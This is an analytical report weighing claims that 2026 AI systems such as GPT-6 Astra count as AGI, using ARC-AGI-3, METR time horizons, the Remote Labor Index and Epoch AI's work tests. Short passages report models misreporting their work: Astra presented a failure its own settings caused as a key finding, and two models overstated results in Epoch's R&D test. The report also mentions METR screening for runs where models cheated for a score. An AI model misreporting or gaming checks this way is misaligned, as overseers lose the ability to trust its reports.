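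The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. ARC Prize set a human baseline for each level by having members of the public play the games. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100 percent. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio penalizes an AI that finds the answer by trying nearly everything. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games. Under the pass mark ARC Prize set in advance, an AI beats the test when it matches human efficiency on private games it has not seen before.

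When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The next generation did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With preserved reasoning and at its maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

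Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 percent for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two scores, so the others probably had preserved reasoning too. The games are still hard for some new models. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in the same month as Fable 5.2, scored 2.55 percent.

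The human standard is higher than the average tester's performance. ARC Prize included a game if at least two of its ten testers could finish it, and it based the baseline for each level only on people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra is therefore well ahead of ordinary people at this kind of puzzle, at least in the number of actions it needs. But it is much more expensive. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

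ARC Prize warned at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it held that position after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Its definition of AGI also covers any skill a human can acquire, but the test samples only one family of skills. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize cofounder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

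### Is it the model or the harness?

Astra's two scores came from the same model playing the same games, but the model could remember more of its earlier work in one setup than in the other. The model reasons privately before choosing a move. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning itself and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

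OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

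Astra's results support the same conclusion. ARC Prize tested it at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much work the model does before it answers. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. With the Provider Adapter, they were above 96 percent at every setting, and each run cost less than the standard run at the same setting. Remembering what it had already worked out therefore helped the model more than extra computing time did.

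GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on easier games with much the same help from OpenAI. Most of the difference between that score and 99.9 percent must therefore have come from a better model, although The Next Web's title suggests the harness was responsible.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. When people build a harness around particular games, part of the score reflects their understanding of those games. But preserved reasoning is a general setting that OpenAI uses in its ordinary products, and it contains no hints about how to play. Human testers also keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

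The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it for this reason. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness. The higher score is more informative about what a customer can use. Most definitions of AGI refer to a system, which favors testing the model and harness together, provided that the same harness works on tasks its builders didn't have in mind. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

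Forrester based its verdict that Astra had reached "competent AGI" partly on software libraries that Astra built in a third setup, a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run its own code. In one maze game, it wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and cautions that its human testers had no such tools. The runs are good evidence that Astra can build tools, but they don't show how it compares with people.

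### Ten tasks, eight to pass

The bet between Marcus and Brundage covers a much wider range of abilities. They describe four of the tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability and four as being at the limits of the most proficient humans. In the order of their list, the tasks are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
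- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system that completed all six tasks in the first two groups would still have to complete two of the hardest tasks to reach the required eight.

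The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, when Astra came out, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. He has a stake in the answer, and a panel of judges will make the final decision. Under the rules, the judges should also consider whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task could therefore count even if no company had built a product for it.

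AI now looks close to passing at least two of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, and OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the bet covers "almost any" new game, including fast, three-dimensional ones, and both of these examples are turn-based. Under the agreed test for translating proofs, an AI must successfully translate all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalize and check a very hard proof about the equations of fluid flow. This one success suggests that translating all 20 is within reach, but it doesn't meet the test.

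Books and screenplays are harder to judge because they depend on taste. Those tasks, like the scientific discovery, must also be done with little or no human involvement, so a good script wouldn't count if a writer had spent months prompting a model to produce it. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of the bet.

Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a way to make the "well-educated adult" definition concrete. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". On the available evidence, he is right about both the bet and the definition, because the bet includes work that only a few people can do and the definition includes ordinary abilities, such as remembering last week, that AI still lacks.

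### Google DeepMind's two yardsticks

To count as "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's Levels scale, an AI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Todd notes that even the 2025 update of the paper put AI one level lower, at Emerging. Writing before Astra, he listed several things AI did worse than almost all humans, including managing projects for more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to scam it, and learning from experience for longer than about a week.

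Part of Todd's list is already out of date. He wrote that the best models couldn't beat Pokémon, a children's game, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* by looking at the screen. He also wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time per task. This is progress, but it doesn't establish a performance level without a score for skilled people on the same tasks. Company launch figures also need some care. The Next Web reports that five numbers on OpenAI's launch page changed after publication, including Astra's rate of made-up statements, which went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back again.

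A larger problem is that the published definition has no fixed list of tasks, so two people could both follow it and rate Astra very differently. One who chose mostly mathematics, coding and general knowledge could rate it far above Competent, while one who chose projects lasting for weeks could keep it at Emerging.

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework is an attempt to fix this. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They propose testing an AI on each ability with questions kept out of its training, giving the same questions to a representative sample of adults, and working out where the AI falls in the range of human scores.

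Many of the tests didn't exist yet, so Google offered $200,000 in prizes for people to design them, concentrating on the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and self-control) and social cognition. The announcement included no model scores and no pass mark. Once finished, the tests would produce ten comparisons with people, but someone would still have to decide how weak a system could be on one of them and still count as AGI.

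### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues set a pass mark of 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent on their tests, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. The definition's official page lists no later model, so the latest published scores are more than a year old in a field that changes every month. Anyone could update them, because the framework specifies tasks that a person can check by hand.

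GPT-5's results were very uneven. The model scored the full ten points for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing, but only 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge without making things up. It scored 3 for speed and zero for storing new long-term memories, where GPT-4 also scored zero.

Astra would probably do better than GPT-5, but perhaps by less than its achievements suggest. If it earned full marks for knowledge and reasoning but made no other progress over GPT-5, its total would be 61 percent. Proving a famous conjecture would not raise its score, because the test covers the mathematics of a well-educated adult, for which GPT-5 already had full marks. The remaining points would have to come from memory, perception and speed.

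Whether today's systems pass probably depends on memory. The memory tests include following a user's preferences over time without reminders, retaining a procedure, and recalling a story after a delay. Astra can learn the rules of a strange game in one session but, as Forrester noted, doesn't retain what it learned in the next. A harness that saves notes and retrieves them later might earn some of the ten points for memory, as Todd expected for GPT-5.4. To earn all ten, the system would have to find and use the right note months later, and the tester would have to accept notes as memory.

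Adam Khoja, who helped to write the definition, expects the remaining gaps to close fairly soon. In a comment on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gives a 50 percent chance that a system will score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. But a score of 95 percent falls slightly short of the definition, because a system could reach it with only half the marks for long-term memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition requires parity with people across the whole profile, so strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another.

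### Tests without a result for Astra

The AGI Society published its comparison four days after Huang's announcement. The Society collected tests that researchers have proposed over several decades and looked for evidence on Astra specifically. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the oldest test, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also found only earlier GPT results for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. That test may not be much use for today's AI, since developers can't fully explain most of what a large language model produces.

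Other tests on the Society's list involve a body. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra is software, so it could attempt this only by controlling a robot, and it might fail because of the robot's hands. The robot student test requires a machine to attend university and earn a degree. The employment test, proposed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. This test is closer to the standard in OpenAI's Charter.

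The Society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. One expert told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single accepted test. That seems right, because any one test can cover only some abilities. Several tests together could still cover most of what people mean by general intelligence, but too many of them currently have no score for the models that people are calling AGI.

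### Famous proofs and missing abilities

The most striking evidence for AGI comes from mathematics. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* reports that Astra solved ten of the open problems OpenAI gave it before its release, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to OpenAI, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks.

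Very few people could do any of this, and none of it could be done by looking up an answer. These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have read, but weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics suits the way AI companies train these models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of knowledge and a computer can check whether an answer is right. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for managing a difficult colleague or deciding which research question is worth asking. ARC Prize made this argument before Astra, and Astra's success in unfamiliar games weakens it, since the model had no knowledge of them. However, the games still give clear feedback, because a player either reaches the next level or doesn't.

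It also matters which system produced a result. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only formalized and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI has in its laboratory, but it doesn't show that the model OpenAI sells could have found the solution. Crediting one product with the best results of several systems would overstate how general that product is.

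Astra's own scores are uneven too. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, with the standard harness, it scored 62.7 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a broad index of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison (2026) quotes, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

The lack of lasting learning matters under more definitions of AGI than any other gap, because most definitions require a system to learn new skills and some require it to retain them. Only some definitions require physical skill.

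| Test or definition | Pass mark | Verdict on Astra | Deciding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Human efficiency on unseen games | Passes with preserved reasoning (99.9%), falls short with the standard harness (62.7%) | Memory between moves; ARC Prize doesn't treat a pass as proof of AGI |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Not shown; the judges have yet to rule | Top-level writing and discovery with little human help |
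| Levels, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not shown; the 2025 rating for AI was Emerging | Long projects and lasting learning; no fixed list of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework | None set | No verdict possible yet | Tests for five of the ten abilities |
| Well-educated adult | 100% | No published score, but very probably fails; GPT-5 had 57% | Storing new long-term memories |
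| Imitation game and Lovelace Test | Passing for a person; creating something its designers can't explain | No result for Astra | Only earlier GPT models have results |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Can't take it without a robot | Physical skill |

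## How much human work can agents do, and how fast is that growing?

By November 2026, the best agents succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. They did much worse on ordinary office and research work. That month, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee on any task. People who say that agents amount to AGI usually cite the software results, but most definitions of AGI require a much wider range of abilities.

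### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of agents' progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople often post it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

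1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
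3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score by cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic, or S-shaped. If *h* is the model's time horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a long time horizon may still be dependable only on very short tasks. For example, if the horizon is five hours and *k* is 1 for simplicity, the model would succeed at 80 percent of 75-minute tasks and 91 percent of 30-minute tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes.

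The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, but an agent that runs all night might achieve only what a person could do in an hour. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

A model's success rate varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could get a lot of value from the model by learning which tasks fall into each group.

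The people METR times also know nothing about the project beforehand, like a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so a task METR rates at two hours may take less time for the worker an agent might replace.

### The November 2026 results

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes in March 2025. Within a year, the tasks were almost too easy to measure new models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

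METR therefore added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in the 20 months between the two reports, or one every four months. This is a crude estimate from two points, but it is close to METR's figure. The title *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) overstates this, since 27 hours is a little over three working days.

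Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge this trend from one new model. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after joining METR and seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

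An error that large would mean the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But it would shift a forecast by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is little more than one doubling. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR may have hired better people for its harder tasks. That would affect the growth rate, because those people would have finished faster, making the hardest tasks look shorter than they are and causing METR to underestimate progress. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates anyway.

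### From 30 minutes to a century

Sequoia used METR's trend in its January 2026 essay, which argued that long-horizon agents are AGI. Sequoia estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and that this duration was doubling about every seven months. On that basis, it expected agents to manage a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

An eight-hour day is 16 times as long as 30 minutes, so reaching it takes four doublings. At seven months each, four doublings take 28 months, from January 2026 to May 2028. At METR's newer rate of 3.6 months each, they take a little over 14 months, until about March 2027. The table uses the same calculation for longer tasks, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

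| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Sequoia's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | May 2028 | March 2027 | 2028 |
| A year | 12 | January 2033 | August 2029 | 2034 |
| A century | 18.6 | November 2036 | August 2031 | 2037 |

Sequoia's dates are about right given its assumptions, so the assumptions deserve more attention than the arithmetic. The faster rate makes all the dates earlier.

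METR's trend is for tasks that a model completes half the time, but Sequoia applies it to tasks that agents complete reliably. Sequoia's starting point is reasonable, because METR's highest measured horizon was about five hours when the essay appeared, and a model with that horizon could well be dependable for 30 minutes, as in the example of the curve. But whether agents can already do a day's work depends on which standard is used. By the 50 percent standard, they passed the eight-hour mark as early as February 2026, with Opus 4.6. By Sequoia's stricter standard, March 2027 is an optimistic date.

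METR's findings partly support Sequoia. It found very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success and expects the same at higher levels. It hasn't measured a 99 percent horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On the simplified curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

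Sequoia also assumes that the trend will continue at a steady rate, though it hasn't been perfectly steady so far. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. Progress could speed up if agents help to build better agents. In an assessment described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

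The longer extrapolations are much weaker than the one for a single day. Reaching a day takes four doublings, and METR has already observed more than four at the 50 percent level. Reaching a century takes nearly 19, and nobody could check the result by timing a person. Many century-long jobs are also collections of smaller ones, such as Sequoia's example of mining every customer support ticket a company has ever received. METR would count that as a short task done many times.

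The weakest assumption is that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to other work. AI companies' training methods work best where a computer can check the result, as it can with mathematical proofs. Epoch AI found that AI's recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these evaluations useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models did improve somewhat at designing evaluations. Faisal says METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the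 bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to give a growth rate, so Sequoia's calculation can't be repeated for work that depends on judgment.

### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

Studies of real work avoid some of these problems, because the tasks come from employers or clients. The broadest is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Clients had paid freelancers to do its 240 projects, which span 23 fields. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the human professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

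The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent. The most common fault, work below professional standard, accounted for 45.6 percent of failures, and incomplete or malformed work accounted for another 35.7 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which Huang had called AGI.

This is very fast progress on paid work, and it is much better evidence than Sequoia's single recruiting story because the number of failures is known. But Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly six projects out of ten. The index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely from a written brief, which leaves out most of what managers, nurses and teachers do.

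To find out whether agents could do its own staff's jobs, Epoch AI tested them on regular tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the results against a list of what it would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent.

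Some of the failures were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

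In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task.

That result sounds worse than it is because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, only those it can't do yet will remain. The test is good for finding what agents still get wrong, but it doesn't measure what share of Epoch's work they could take over.

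### Research inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents used daily by the company's own researchers completed assigned research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same period, according to The Rundown AI.

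Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. Taken at face value, this means the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, so progress on real work has been fast too. But the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs were worth delegating, which would raise the success rate even if the models had stayed the same.

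The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding. Inference coding means writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. The failures are surprising because coding is supposed to be what agents do best. Watching a training run may take hours but involves fairly simple decisions, whereas a small mistake in inference code can make all of it useless.

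In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. A month later, its agents were failing at about two-thirds of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Both claims can be true if the system completes such tasks only some of the time, but people expect a human intern to be more reliable.

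*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by an author and investor, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons are far shorter on real work. Naam estimates that agents complete, 80 percent of the time, tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The OpenAI figure is plausible. A logistic curve drawn through the company's two October success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. But the curve is based on only two points, and the 80 percent horizon is well outside the range they cover. Some research tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. This is less of a problem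 for METR, because people have completed most of its original tasks.

Naam goes too far in concluding that METR's chart is wrong. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's job. But Naam's comparison does undermine how forecasters and investors use the chart when they treat hours of benchmark tasks as hours of employment.

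In October, Epoch AI also tested whether agents could come up with a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models got further, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether agents can invent one. The test covered only one training method, and better models have come out since. Even so, the result fits with interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

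### Why all of these results can be true

The studies measure different things, and the differences mostly explain the results.

| Study | Who prepares the task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Evaluators, who make it self-contained | A program accepts the answer | 50% at 27 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | A client, in a written brief | At least as good as a professional's work | 41.3% of projects |
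| Epoch AI's own work | Staff, who expect the agent to gather context | Every item on the rubric | No task passed |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Researchers, in the course of their work | Completed without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Inventing a training method | Evaluators, who supply only the goal | As much improvement as the human method | 15% of the human gain |

When a task is self-contained and has a clear test of success, someone has already decided what needs doing and how to recognize a good result, which is the difficult part of many jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Code can pass its tests and still be too badly organized for a company to use.

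Real work also tends to be all or nothing, so small differences in quality matter. Suppose a project has ten requirements, and the client rejects it if any is missing. An agent that meets each requirement 69 percent of the time would satisfy the client only about 2.5 percent of the time (0.69 to the tenth power). At 91.5 percent per requirement, it would succeed 41 percent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a fairly ordinary improvement in quality could produce the rise in the Remote Labor Index. The same effect explains how a model can earn 65 percent of the marks at Epoch and complete none of the tasks.

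To complete 90 percent of projects successfully instead of 41 percent, agents would need a success rate of about 99 percent on each requirement. That is only a few points higher than their current rate, but it means eliminating roughly seven out of every eight remaining errors. If agents manage it, the change will seem sudden to employers, because work that used to need fixing no longer will. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, with people handing over each task once agents meet the standard for it. But if the last errors come from poor judgment, progress on checkable tasks may do little to remove them.

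### Products, adoption and productivity

The number of agents on sale is poor evidence of what agents can do, partly because many products with that label aren't agents. Some companies rename chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents, which the research firm Gartner calls "agent washing". In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. It also predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or inadequate risk controls.

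Gartner made that forecast before any of the agents in the 2026 studies existed, so it can't be used to judge them. Gartner also expected agents to make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, which means it wasn't predicting that agents would fail. A company can cancel a project because the product is bad or because it used a good product for the wrong job. The forecast is most useful as a warning against counting product launches as evidence of AGI.

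National statistics show little sign of a transformation so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, roughly the average annual increase since the 1940s. If agents had taken over one in twenty working hours across the economy during that year, with no loss of output, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5 percent. AI may account for part of the 2.1 percent, but if it had replaced a large share of human work that year, output per hour would have risen much more.

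The usual reply is that adoption lags behind ability. Companies have to redesign jobs, connect agents to their data, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so it couldn't have affected productivity in the summer. Cost may slow adoption too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few other employers would spend that much per worker.

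This reply is right about productivity, which reflects how widely people use AI more than what it can do. But slow adoption doesn't explain why agents failed in the studies of real work, where Epoch's staff and the Remote Labor Index gave them the tasks directly. OpenAI's own use of agents comes even closer to testing the argument. Its researchers help build the best models and get early access to them, and on average each one keeps agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Agents there still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that people gave them.

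But agents can be very valuable without being reliable. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. That makes sense if checking an agent's work takes much less time than doing the work. A researcher can then start five attempts, throw away four and still save time. Such a tool could bring in a lot of revenue while falling well short of an independent worker.

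### Which definitions this evidence satisfies

Sequoia's definition, the ability to figure things out, is the easiest to satisfy. Agents that complete multi-day software tasks and two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects meet it. Sequoia's hiring test is harder to pass. A client could reasonably hire Fable 5.2 for a project and check the result, but wouldn't keep a freelancer whose work fell short on six out of ten projects unless the freelancer was very cheap.

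METR's results also fill a gap in Forrester's case that its first stage of AGI has arrived, because Forrester hadn't scored the multi-day tasks. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence that agents can now do such tasks in software at least half the time, and the first stage requires only one domain. It isn't evidence that agents have reached Forrester's later stages, which require several domains.

Agents may well match the median skilled adult in coding, as Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" requires, but the judgment tasks and Epoch's rubrics suggest that they don't yet do so in research planning or design. The evidence has little bearing on the definition based on a well-educated adult, because a model can finish a three-day task in one session and retain nothing from it.

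OpenAI's Charter sets the standard closest to what these studies measure, and they don't show agents meeting it. The Charter requires AI to outperform people at most paid work, but the best agent equals or beats a professional on 41.3 percent of freelance projects. Those projects exclude physical work and nearly all work that depends on knowing an organization from the inside. Transformative AI, which people define by its effect on economic growth rather than its abilities, is even further off, judging by productivity growth of 2.1 percent.

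The evidence is more favorable to the claim that AGI is near. A score that rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months could pass 50 percent very soon. Anyone who rules out agents meeting the Charter's standard for remote work within a few years has to explain why the improvement should stop. The best available reason is that agents' judgment is still poor, though it is improving at a rate nobody has yet measured.

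## How much money has been committed, and does repaying it require AGI?

Five American technology companies have promised to spend more than $3 trillion, mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. To repay what the largest of them plan to spend in 2026 alone, AI would have to bring in about $390 billion a year, roughly four times what the two leading independent labs earn. That would not require AGI by most definitions. But the companies intend to keep spending, and some plans for the next decade are so large that repaying the money might require something close to AGI.

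### Five kinds of money

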